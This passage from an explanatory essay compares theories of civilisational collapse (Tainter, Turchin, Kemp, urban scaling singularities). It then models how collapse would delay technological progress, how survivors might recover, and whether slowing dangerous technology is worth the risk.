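This escape through energy suggests an objection to applying the theory today. According to the Niskanen Center's *The Possible Relevance of Joseph Tainter*, the theory relies heavily on premodern conditions, in which a state could gain new wealth mainly through conquest and plunder. Modern societies can also invent cheaper ways of doing things, so Tainter's warning applies to them mainly if invention has diminishing returns too.

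Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter (2010), in *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation*, looked for such returns in US patents. Between 1974 and 2005, the number of patents per inventor fell by more than a fifth, while the average team behind a patent grew by about half. Strumsky and colleagues cautiously concluded that people may be wrong to expect future innovation to be as productive as in the recent past. Tainter went further in a later article from Utah State University, saying that the innovation system was on course to become "either unproductive or unaffordable" unless something unforeseen happened.

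The patent result is consistent with the evidence that research productivity is falling, but it is a weak test of the theory of collapse. Patents per inventor fall whenever teams get larger, even if the larger teams make more valuable inventions. The data also don't measure benefits. In the table, returns diminish from the second layer onwards, but the fifth layer is the first to take more than it brings. Placing a modern society on that scale would require knowing what its inventions are worth.

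Tainter's evidence on health care has a similar weakness. His index divides American life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health. If that share doubles, life expectancy must also double to keep the index from falling, which is a very demanding standard.

It is also hard to tell in advance how much complexity a society can sustain. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, a reader's review of the 1988 book, compares this limit to the length of a candle wick, which depends on factors like how many people the land can feed and whether there are rich neighbours to conquer. Historians can estimate the limit after a collapse, but a theory that does so only afterwards is very hard to refute.

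The most basic objection is that much complexity may not solve anyone's problems. Garden Earth's *Is an increasing complexity a result of inevitable processes* questions whether efforts to solve real problems are its main source. A palace and a large court also need specialists, rules and taxes, but mostly benefit the people at the top. Two other theories start from the competition for those benefits.

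### Too many candidates for too few posts

Peter Turchin developed structural-demographic theory from the sociologist Jack Goldstone's work on revolutions. According to the theory, when workers become plentiful, wages fall behind output per head, and the difference goes to landowners and employers. More families become rich, and more of their children expect to hold high office, but the number of high offices grows much more slowly.

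This produces what Turchin calls elite overproduction. If the number of candidates for 100 posts rises by two-thirds, from 120 to 200, the number who miss out rises fivefold, from 20 to 100. Some of those who miss out have the money and education to organise discontented workers against the government. Meanwhile, the state's debts grow, making it harder to pay its soldiers or buy off its opponents.

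Turchin combines these pressures in an index:

political stress = popular distress × elite competition × fiscal strain.

Popular distress is higher when wages are low relative to output per head, and when more people live in cities or are in their twenties. Elite competition depends on elites' incomes and on the number of elites relative to the posts available. Fiscal strain is public debt relative to output, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. Turchin multiplies these three factors together, so stress rises about 3.4-fold if each rises by half.

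In a letter to *Nature* in 2010, Turchin predicted growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. He noted that American political violence had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, and expected another peak around 2020. In his book *Ages of Discord* (2016), he again forecast a peak in the 2020s. Mass protests followed the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020, and in January 2021 a crowd stormed the US Capitol to stop Congress from confirming the presidential election result. Turchin and Andrey Korotayev reviewed the forecast in 2020 and found that demonstrations and riots had increased sharply in the United States, Britain and several other European countries.

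Turchin deserves credit for publishing his forecast when few others expected unrest to rise. But any decade brings either more unrest or less, so getting the direction right once is weak evidence for a detailed theory. The fifty-year cycle is based on only three peaks, and there was no peak around 1820, when the cycle implies one. The pandemic, which the theory did not predict, also contributed to the disorder of 2020. Many historians doubt that riot counts from old newspapers are reliably comparable with those from modern databases.

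The forecast also concerned unrest rather than collapse. Goldstone's main cases include the English Civil War of the 1640s, which brought down the monarchy for eleven years. England still kept its towns, trades and printing presses, and began to industrialise about a century later. A crisis of this kind can interrupt research without causing a dark age.

### Inequality and extraction

Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who studies catastrophic risk, considers inequality the main cause of collapse. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), which draws on more than 400 societies over 5,000 years, he calls a society a "Goliath" when a few people dominate the rest and control their energy and labour. Such societies arose where rulers could seize a storable crop such as grain and keep the best weapons for themselves, and where deserts, seas or hostile neighbours stopped their subjects from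 leaving.

In Kemp's account, the rulers of a Goliath compete for status and take a growing share of its wealth. This leads to corruption, overexpansion and infighting, and leaves ordinary people poorer and less willing to defend the state. A drought or an invasion that the society would once have survived can then destroy it. Kemp argues that many people were better off after past collapses, because they no longer paid taxes to those rulers. He expects a modern collapse to be much worse, because people now depend on distant specialists and governments have nuclear weapons.

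Tainter rejected this kind of explanation in 1988. He argued that exploitation is normal in societies with rulers, so it can't explain why they fall when they do. Kemp can reply that inequality grows over time and is dangerous only in its later stages. To test this, researchers would have to measure inequality in many societies, both shortly before they collapsed and at times when they didn't. For most ancient societies, the only evidence of inequality is the size of houses and the contents of graves.

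In 2023 Marten Scheffer, Kemp and colleagues published a more limited test, comparing how long 324 premodern states had lasted. A state's yearly risk of ending rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then stayed roughly constant. The rise suggests that something about ageing makes states more vulnerable, but that could be inequality, burdensome complexity or exhausted soil. The levelling-off is harder to explain if these problems keep getting worse, unless the states that survived for two centuries were unusually resilient from the start.

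### Cities that grow towards infinity

Rapid growth as such doesn't cause collapse in any of these theories. Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) do see a danger in acceleration. Much like Toffler, they argue in *A World of Views* that people can't revise their picture of the world fast enough, and that policies based on an outdated picture make society less stable.

Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, give a mathematical version of the danger. They compared cities of different sizes and found that many quantities follow

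Y = Y₀ N^β,

where N is a city's population, Y is some total such as wages, and Y₀ is a constant. The exponent β (beta) determines what happens to the amount per person.

| Quantity | β | Change per person when population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| New patents, United States | 1.27 | +21% |
| Serious crimes, United States | 1.16 | +12% |
| Total wages, United States | 1.12 | +9% |
| Household electricity, Germany | 1.00 | none |
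| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | −11% |
| Petrol stations, United States | 0.77 | −15% |

Larger cities need fewer roads and petrol stations per person because more people share them. They also have higher wages, more patents and more crime per person, which Bettencourt and colleagues attribute to more contact between people.

They then suppose that a city uses its resources to maintain its present inhabitants and to add new ones. If maintaining a person costs R a year and adding a person costs E, its population grows at the rate

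dN/dt = (Y₀/E) N^β − (R/E) N.

This is the research loop's growth equation with a term added for upkeep. If β is below 1, upkeep eventually uses all the resources and the population levels off. If β is above 1, resources grow faster than upkeep, and a city that starts above a certain size would reach an infinite population at a finite date. Since real resources are limited, Bettencourt and colleagues expect the city to run short before that date, then stagnate and collapse.

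A major innovation can prevent this by changing the constants and starting a new cycle. But the city is larger at the start of the new cycle, so it has less time before the next crisis. If Y₀ and R are about equal, the time to infinity is roughly

t = (E/R) / ((β − 1) N^(β−1)).

The intervals shrink because N is in the denominator. Bettencourt and colleagues take E/R to be about 20 years, the time a person needs to become productive, and estimate an interval of 50 years for a city of one million. This estimate corresponds to a β of about 1.1. The table applies the formula to larger populations and a slightly higher β.

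| Population at the start of a cycle | Interval if β = 1.1 | Interval if β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50 years | 6 years |
| 10 million | 40 years | 4 years |
| 8 billion | 20 years | 1 year |

The exponents that Bettencourt and colleagues measured for wealth and innovation range from 1.08 to 1.34, so we can't tell from their data whether a large city must reinvent itself once in a generation or every few years.

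Their historical evidence is the population of New York City, which had successively shorter periods of accelerating growth. A curve with a β of 1.09 fits these periods well. But the population grew only from 7.9 million in 1950 to 8.8 million in 2020, and the city neither collapsed nor stopped producing wealth. The equation excludes this possibility because in it all spare resources go into producing more people. In New York, as in the world as a whole, rising incomes stopped having that effect.

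### From many cities to one growing city

The exponents come from comparing many cities in the same year, but the growth equation uses them to predict how one city changes over time. *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026) shows that the exponent across cities can be very different from the exponent for a single city as it grows. Suppose one city has a million people on 100 square kilometres and another has four million on 200. Comparing them gives an exponent of 0.5 for area. But if each city doubles its area whenever its population doubles, its own exponent is 1. The comparison gives a lower figure because the second city was denser to begin with.

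They found a similar pattern in real data. Across 19 cities, the exponent for area was between 0.5 and 0.7, although individual cities mostly spread in proportion to their population. Across 363 American urban areas, the exponent for wages stayed near 1.13 from 1969 to 2015. When Marquis and Barthelemy followed each urban area over time, the average exponent was 4 to 5. An exponent that high probably reflects general wage growth. If population rises by 1 per cent and wages by 5 per cent, the exponent is 5, even if the extra people did not cause the rise in wages.

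Other researchers remove these general trends first. *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities* (Ribeiro, Meirelles and colleagues, 2020) did this for more than 5,500 Brazilian cities. The exponents for output still differed from city to city, but among cities growing fast enough they averaged close to 1.04, the exponent found by comparing cities with each other. The method didn't work for the length of water pipes. *A common trajectory recapitulated by urban economies* (2018) reports a similar result from American employment data for 1998 to 2013. Once national and global effects are removed, larger cities look like later stages of smaller ones.

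These results give the scaling laws some meaning for individual cities, but they don't support the argument for a singularity. Removing the national trend shows how a city performs relative to the rest of the country, whereas the argument about collapse concerns the city's total growth. An exponent of 1.04 would also make the danger remote, because the formula would give an interval of at least 200 years even for a city of eight billion people.

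A whole civilisation also differs from a city in having no outside partners. Yang, Jackson and Kempes (2024), in *Inter-city firm connections and the scaling of urban economic indicators*, argue that a city's output depends significantly on its connections to other cities, especially through multinational firms. A large city may therefore be productive partly because it has access to people and customers elsewhere. The world as a whole has no such access, so it may not have the same exponent as its cities.

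### Burnout or a choice to slow down

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, nevertheless extend the argument to civilisations. They suggest that the internet is turning the world into a single city, where people can interact without living near one another. If this global city also has a β above 1, it will need major innovations at ever shorter intervals. Eventually an innovation will arrive too late, and the civilisation will suffer what they call asymptotic burnout, either a collapse or a return to a lower level of activity.

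The alternative is a "homeostatic awakening", in which a civilisation understands the danger in time and chooses stability over growth. Wong and Bartlett cite small examples, including the ban on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, the moratorium on whaling, and the reduction in nuclear warheads from more than 70,000 during the Cold War to fewer than 14,000. These show that governments can agree to stop something harmful, but giving up growth would be much harder because most people benefit from it.

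Wong and Bartlett think their hypothesis could also explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, since those that didn't burn out would have stopped expanding. But the silence has many other possible explanations, including that life is rare. Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that there is no evidence yet for their idea and that it depends on Bettencourt's equation being correct and applying to a connected world. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses the hypothesis to argue for a worldwide forecasting system, but it also calls extending the equation to a whole civilisation contestable.

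Wong and Bartlett say that if β is between 1 and 2, the intervals add up to infinity, so a civilisation could in principle keep innovating forever. That is true if each cycle adds the same number of people. But if the population doubles in each cycle, the intervals add up to a finite time for any β above 1. For a population that starts at eight billion and a β of 1.1, the total is about 300 years.

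But population growth shortens the intervals only slowly. With a β of 1.1, cutting the interval from 20 years to 10 would take a thousandfold increase in population, to eight trillion people, so something else would have to drive the burnout. Wong and Bartlett suggest artificial agents, which might interact with one another far more than people can and push β above 2. This is possible, but the only measured exponents come from human cities.

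In a third outcome, growth slows without a collapse or a collective decision. LePoire points out in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* that world population stopped growing hyperbolically in the 1960s, and he thinks technology may do the same. He expects slower change to relieve some of the strain, because skills would stay useful for longer and people could test new technology properly before everyone depended on it.

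### Signs before a collapse

The theories lead us to expect different signs in the decades before a collapse.

| Theory | Expected signs | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tainter's costly complexity | Spending on administration, defence and research rises faster than its benefits, and reserves shrink | Societies collapse while new spending still pays well |
| Turchin's elite competition | Wages lag behind output per head, more people compete for each elite post, and debt and distrust rise | States break down when wages are high and elites are united |
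| Kemp's extraction | Wealth and power become concentrated, and people stop defending the state | Equal societies collapse as often as unequal ones |
| Singularity in cities and civilisations | Growth accelerates, and major innovations arrive at shorter intervals until one comes too late | Growth slows for decades without a collapse |

Some of these signs fit several theories. Rising public debt could mean that new spending brings too little benefit, as Tainter would expect, or that the rich have avoided taxes, as Kemp would. Turchin's signs are the easiest to check in a modern country because governments publish figures for wages and debt. Tainter's are the hardest, since nobody has a good measure of the benefits of complexity.

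Evidence from New York and from the world population counts against the last theory, as do the decades after the Second World War. From 1950 to 1973, western Europe and the United States grew exceptionally fast, and no country there collapsed. Wages mostly kept up with output, and inequality was low by historical standards, so Turchin and Kemp would expect those years to be fairly safe.

How people share the gains may therefore matter more than the speed of growth. If machines replaced most workers, output could grow very fast while wages fell behind and many educated people lost the careers they had trained for. Turchin's theory would then predict serious unrest. Tainter's prediction would depend on whether the machines saved more resources in running the society than their added complexity used up.

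## What a collapse would do to the path towards a singularity

The theories of collapse don't predict a date, but the growth equation gives a rough idea of how long a collapse would delay a singularity. The calculations below use the feedback loop that runs away in 100 years, with initial growth of 2 per cent a year and p = 1.5. They are an original illustration, not a published forecast.

### How far a collapse moves the date

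If the level of technology, A, starts at 1, then in this example 1/√A also starts at 1 and falls by 0.01 a year. It reaches zero in year 100, when A becomes infinite. A collapse that halves A at the start would raise 1/√A to 1.41 and delay the singularity to year 141. The same proportional loss in year 50 would delay it only to year 121, because 1/√A would have fallen to 0.5 by then and the collapse would raise it to only 0.71.

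Lasting damage to institutions causes a longer delay. If a collapse leaves technology untouched but halves the efficiency of research institutions, the wait doubles to 200 years, as it does when a society halves its research budget. If the institutions recover after 30 years, the delay is 15 years.

Collapses might also recur. The next table assumes that one strikes every 50 years and destroys the same share of technology each time.

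| Technology lost in each collapse | Year in which the model reaches infinity |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 25% | 109 |
| 50% | 129 |
| 70% | 196 |
| 74% | 293 |
| 75% or more | Never |

Technology grows fourfold in the first 50 years, so a collapse at that point that destroys 75 per cent of it returns the society to its starting level. If collapses recur every 50 years and destroy more than that, each cycle starts lower than the one before and the singularity never arrives. If they came every 25 years, losses of more than 44 per cent each time would be enough to prevent it.

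Real collapses happen at unpredictable times. If the risk of one is 0.5 per cent every year, a society has a 61 per cent chance of getting through 100 years without a collapse and a 37 per cent chance of getting through 200. A society with weaker research institutions would take longer to reach a singularity, so it would also face a greater risk of collapse along the way.

The model leaves out the deaths of researchers, the years of disorder after a collapse, and the possibility that a collapse might break the loop by pushing p down to 1 or lower. These omissions make it too optimistic. On the other hand, it is too pessimistic in assuming that people relearn a technique as slowly as they first discovered it, since copying a surviving machine is usually much faster than inventing one. The yearly risk stays constant in the model, though new weapons could raise it and new medicines could lower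 it. The model also assumes that growth always resumes, however much people have lost.

### A civilisation without an outside

In the past, when one society collapsed or fell behind, people in another country often continued to make progress. The Phoenicians could still write when the Greeks could not, and Europe kept advancing after China lost its lead. The forum essay *Why safety is not safe* argues that such outside societies have repeatedly saved progress and that globalisation may soon leave none.

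The essay opens in the year 3009 with a librarian who travels by horse and cart. He wants to know why an earlier civilisation that was said to have reached the moon disappeared, but he finds no trace of a great disaster and dies without an answer. The essay argues that the obscure forces that ended China's lead did far more harm than war, plague or famine, and that they could stop a worldwide civilisation in the same way. It proposes creating a new outside by settling other planets while technology is still improving.

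Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher who trained as a classicist, makes a similar argument in an essay on Edge. He writes that earlier civilisations all failed but progress moved to another region each time, whereas today's single global civilisation would fail everywhere at once. He particularly fears that people will turn against science, and gives the example of Saint Jerome, who gave up reading the classical authors in 375 after a dream in which he was whipped for his love of Cicero. This is weak evidence about Rome's collapse, because a loss of interest in Cicero can't explain why British potters stopped using the wheel. Hostility to science could still spread through many countries at once.

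David Manheim argues more generally that a certain kind of complexity makes a system fragile, and he suggests that a technological civilisation may be unable to avoid this fragility.

Whether any region escapes a collapse depends mostly on how likely regions are to fail together. Suppose the world has five regions, and each has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing in a given century. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five collapse is one in 100,000. Add a 1 per cent chance of a shock that brings down every region, and the risk of a worldwide collapse rises to about 1 per cent, a thousand times higher. Adding more regions would barely reduce that risk, because the shock would reach them too.

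Many disasters would probably spare some regions. Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's view that climate change would do relatively little harm to temperate countries, while hot and poor ones would suffer badly. A nuclear war between northern powers might leave much of the Southern Hemisphere unbombed, although smoke in the atmosphere could ruin harvests there. A surviving region might be unable to make advanced computer chips, but it could teach and equip harder-hit regions. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 per cent to 25 per cent in some 50 years, largely by adopting technology that other countries already had.

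Such a rescue would be easier because the same knowledge is held in many places. A university in Brazil or New Zealand teaches much the same physics and medicine as one in Germany, so any of them could preserve most of the science they share.

Today's world is also probably not a single system in the sense the argument requires. Trade and the internet connect countries, but each has its own government, army and research budget. No single government could halt research worldwide as the Ming court halted China's voyages, and if one state abandons a line of work, its rivals have strong reasons to continue it.

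The Covid pandemic tested how far trouble spreads through trade. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the host Rob Wiblin said the pandemic had made him more confident, because he could still buy nearly everything even though so much of the economy had shut down. His guest Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge* (2014), a guide to rebuilding civilisation, agreed that governments had kept essential services going impressively well, but pointed out that a disaster capable of causing a collapse would be orders of magnitude worse.

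The single-civilisation argument is more convincing for sudden disasters that cross borders, such as an engineered pandemic, than for the slow stagnation that *Why safety is not safe* emphasises. Stagnation would become worldwide only if dozens of governments made the same mistake and kept making it.

### Relearning from books and ruins

If no region escaped, survivors would have to rebuild without help. EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse* defines this kind of collapse as a drastic, long-lasting fall in population or complexity across almost the whole world. It notes that Toby Ord counts an unrecoverable collapse as one of three main types of existential catastrophe. *Irrecoverable collapse* traces the opposite assumption, that survivors would eventually recover, to the philosopher Derek Parfit. On that assumption, a disaster that kills 99 per cent of people does far less harm to the long-term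 future than one that kills everybody.

The survivors would start with much more knowledge than their ancestors had. Dartnell's favourite example is germ theory. The Romans could make glass, so if somebody had told them what to look for, they could have built a microscope and seen what was making people ill. He tried the first step himself, making crude glass in a weekend from materials including sand, seashells and soda ash.

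Many books would probably survive too. After the Second World War, the president of Harvard asked his librarian about microfilming the most important printed works and burying copies around the country. The librarian drew up a plan for 500,000 volumes, but the two men dropped it, partly because they thought the libraries of small university towns would survive a nuclear war.

Dartnell thinks existing libraries have a different weakness because their books explain how people make things now. A survivor with a hammer and a fire needs the intermediate steps, such as which simple tool to make first in order to make a better one. Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* describes how the designer Thomas Thwaites tried to build an electric toaster from raw materials. He smelted the ore and made plastic from oil, but the toaster worked for only thirty seconds. Even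 a working machine may be of little use on its own. Alexander Rose, head of the Long Now Foundation, points out that people after the fall of Rome had aqueducts all around them, but an aqueduct is worthless without a society to maintain it.

### Metal, fuel and people

Mining companies have already dug up most of the rich ore near the surface. In the comments on *Why safety is not safe*, one participant argues that survivors without modern machinery couldn't reach what remains, so a second attempt at civilisation might be impossible. Others reply that the metal still exists in a much more convenient form than ore. Dartnell agrees, and says that even a thousand years after a collapse, smiths could smelt the rusted frame of a skyscraper with the methods of the 1600s.

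This reply works well for iron and copper, which people use in large pieces, but less well for materials they spread thinly. Much of the phosphorus in fertiliser, for example, washes off fields into rivers and the sea, and nobody can collect it again.

Fuel is a harder problem because burning destroys it. Little easily accessible oil remains, though Dartnell says plenty of coal is still close to the surface in countries such as China and Russia. In an essay that Long Now quotes, he asked whether a society could industrialise without fossil fuels, and answered "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult".

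Electricity would be easier to produce, because people with medieval tools and some knowledge of magnets could attach a generator to a windmill. Researchers who did this with a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, a little over half the energy that an average American uses in all forms. Solar panels would come later, because they need silicon nearly as pure as that in computer chips.

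Smelting metal and making cement require intense heat, which early generators would struggle to supply. Charcoal can supply it, and Brazil still makes some of its steel that way. Forests would soon grow back over abandoned farmland, so a small population would have plenty of wood, but as it grew it would need the land for food again. England ran short of wood near its towns in Elizabethan times and turned to coal, which a society rebuilding after a collapse might not have.

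The number of survivors also affects how many specialists a society can support. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of people would leave about 80 million, roughly the world population in 2500 BC. Dartnell thinks a functioning society needs only thousands or tens of thousands of people. But survivors scattered across several continents might not be able to trade, and a group of 10,000 can't support a steelworks, a medical school and a chip factory at once.

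The survivors would also need spare food. One participant in the discussion of *Why safety is not safe* suggests that any society can tax everyone 10 per cent and employ a tenth of its people as scientists. Another objects that subsistence farmers may not have 10 per cent to spare. The first replies, correctly, that even 2 per cent would support many people. Two per cent of 80 million survivors is 1.6 million, though most of them would have to be smiths, doctors and builders before any could be researchers.

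If progress is proportional to research effort, a permanent hundredfold fall in the number of researchers could lengthen a wait of, say, 100 years to 10,000. A population that had fallen a hundredfold would need about 230 years to regain its old size at 2 per cent growth a year, which is close to the fastest the world's population has ever grown. *Population After a Catastrophe* applies three models of population growth and finds a full recovery unlikely after a major global catastrophe.

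The same essay argues that a surviving society left at a pre-industrial level, with an altered climate and depleted fuel, might never industrialise again and would probably die out eventually. A reader of *Population after a catastrophe* objects that industry would presumably not disappear everywhere, even if 90 per cent of people died.

### Estimates of the time to recover

Luisa Rodriguez, who researched the question under Dartnell's supervision, made some of the few numerical estimates. They come from a draft she finished in 2020 and later released with a warning that parts were probably wrong. She considers a very severe case, in which survivors lose both industry and farming.

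She expects farming to return quickly, since people in several regions invented it independently once the climate was stable. The return of industry is more uncertain because it has started only once. She estimates that the typical wait between farming and industry is 10,000 years if the first Industrial Revolution arrived about when one should have expected it, and about 90,000 years if it was a lucky accident.

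Rodriguez then asks how much faster a second attempt would be, and gives a range for each advantage or handicap.

| What survivors inherit | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Materials and machines, minus depleted resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books and memory | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth, thanks to hygiene and medicine | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
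| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery about three to 90 times as fast as the original development. She therefore estimates that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years in the favourable case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic one.

Most of this speed-up comes from institutions, the factor she calls very speculative. Without that factor, the range would be about half to nine times the original speed. She reasons that institutions and customs often outlast technologies, and that many modern ones go back centuries. A religion or a respect for written law might well survive a collapse, but patent offices and universities that train engineers are much less likely to survive among people who have gone back to hunting and gathering.

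Rodriguez puts the chance of eventual recovery at 97 per cent or more, based on whether natural disasters would wipe people out before they finished rebuilding. Ord and two colleagues estimated from the long survival of the genus *Homo* that the yearly risk of natural extinction is probably below one in 870,000, so people could expect to survive even if recovery took tens of thousands of years. But this calculation assumes that they would recover if they lived long enough, so it can't rule out a society that survives indefinitely without industrialising again. Rodriguez has since become more worried about that outcome, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

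A population that has fallen to tens of thousands might not even survive. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Rodriguez says groups of survivors might avoid one another for fear of infection and so remain too small to last.

Ord is also fairly optimistic. In *The Precipice* (2020), he points out that separate peoples have built civilisations at least seven times, and that scrap iron, domesticated crops and abandoned mines would give survivors a better start than any of those peoples had. His examples are stronger evidence for a return to cities and farming than for a return to industry. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risk, thinks a permanent collapse is unlikely but cannot be ruled out. He is more concerned about which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world. A military dictatorship might rebuild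 industry quickly and then prevent the free research that later growth requires.

### Stagnation or catastrophe

People who worry about collapse disagree about whether to speed technology up or slow it down. *Why safety is not safe* argues for speed, on the grounds that people easily imagine the dangers of new technology but hardly notice the dangers of not having it. It counts more than fifty million deaths a year for lack of better technology, and adds that the present opportunity to advance may never come again. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares humanity to someone climbing a cliff without a rope. If she stays where she is, she will eventually tire and fall, so her best chance is to reach the top.

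The case for slowing down is that the next step may itself be fatal. Manheim discusses Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that continued invention will eventually produce something that devastates civilisation unless societies become much better at preventing its misuse. The first reply to *Why safety is not safe* applies the same concern to AI, arguing that if the first machine with general intelligence quickly becomes far more powerful than people, its makers must get it exactly right, however long that takes. Faster progress is better, on this account, if no such machine is coming and the other dangers are small. The writer concludes that the two sides want much the same future and disagree about probabilities.

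A simple formula shows which ones matter. Let h be the yearly chance of a collapse, u the share of collapses that are permanent, T the years until a dangerous technology arrives, and q the chance that its arrival causes a permanent catastrophe. The chance of coming through safely is

(1 − hu)^T × (1 − q).

A delay increases T, which lowers the first factor. The delay is worthwhile if people use the extra time to reduce q by enough to compensate. Suppose q is 20 per cent without a delay. The table shows how low q must fall to justify waiting ten years.

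| Yearly chance of collapse | If every collapse is permanent | If one in ten is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | below 19.2% | below 19.9% |
| 0.5% | below 15.9% | below 19.6% |
| 2% | below 2.1% | below 18.4% |

A person who expects collapses to be frequent and permanent should reject almost any delay that doesn't nearly eliminate the danger of the new technology, while someone who expects recovery needs very little extra safety to justify the same delay. Estimates of recovery therefore affect policy. According to *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, some people consider preventing collapse a top priority, while others think recovery so likely that they would rather work on the risks of extinction or dystopia.

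The formula leaves out the possibility that a temporary slowdown becomes permanent. Firms that benefit from a ban may lobby to keep it, and the engineers who could restart the work may retire. A 5 per cent chance that a ten-year pause never ends would have about the same effect as a 0.5 per cent yearly risk of permanent collapse, so q would again have to fall below about 16 per cent. The formula also doesn't count the people who die during the wait whom better technology might have saved.

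The least certain estimate is how much safer a delay would make the new technology. A ten-year delay could reduce q a great deal if safety research succeeded, but it might increase q if a less careful country took the lead. There is no historical record for estimating this effect, whereas the history of states provides at least some evidence about collapse.

The choice can also differ from one technology to another. A government could restrict the most dangerous AI systems but speed up vaccines and clean energy, which would lower the yearly risk of collapse while people waited.

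Some measures would help survivors without slowing any research. Dartnell recommends storing seeds that breed true, because many farmers now buy hybrid seed every year and can't replant what they harvest. Wiblin suggests requiring tractors and other essential machines to work without an internet connection. MacAskill proposed buying coal mines and closing them, to leave fuel for a society that has to industrialise again.

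*Should we buy coal mines?* considers buying mines to keep their coal in the ground. Buying and closing a single large American mine would cost more than $500 million, and owners of mines on federal land must extract the coal. One commenter roughly estimates a 2 per cent chance of a global collapse and a 5 per cent chance that industry would never return after one, which gives a 0.1 per cent chance of a collapse that ends industry permanently. Doubling the fossil fuels left in the ground might reduce that risk by a twentieth. By the same estimate, government spending on clean-energy research, which also leaves coal in the ground, would do about 20 times as much good per dollar as buying mines.
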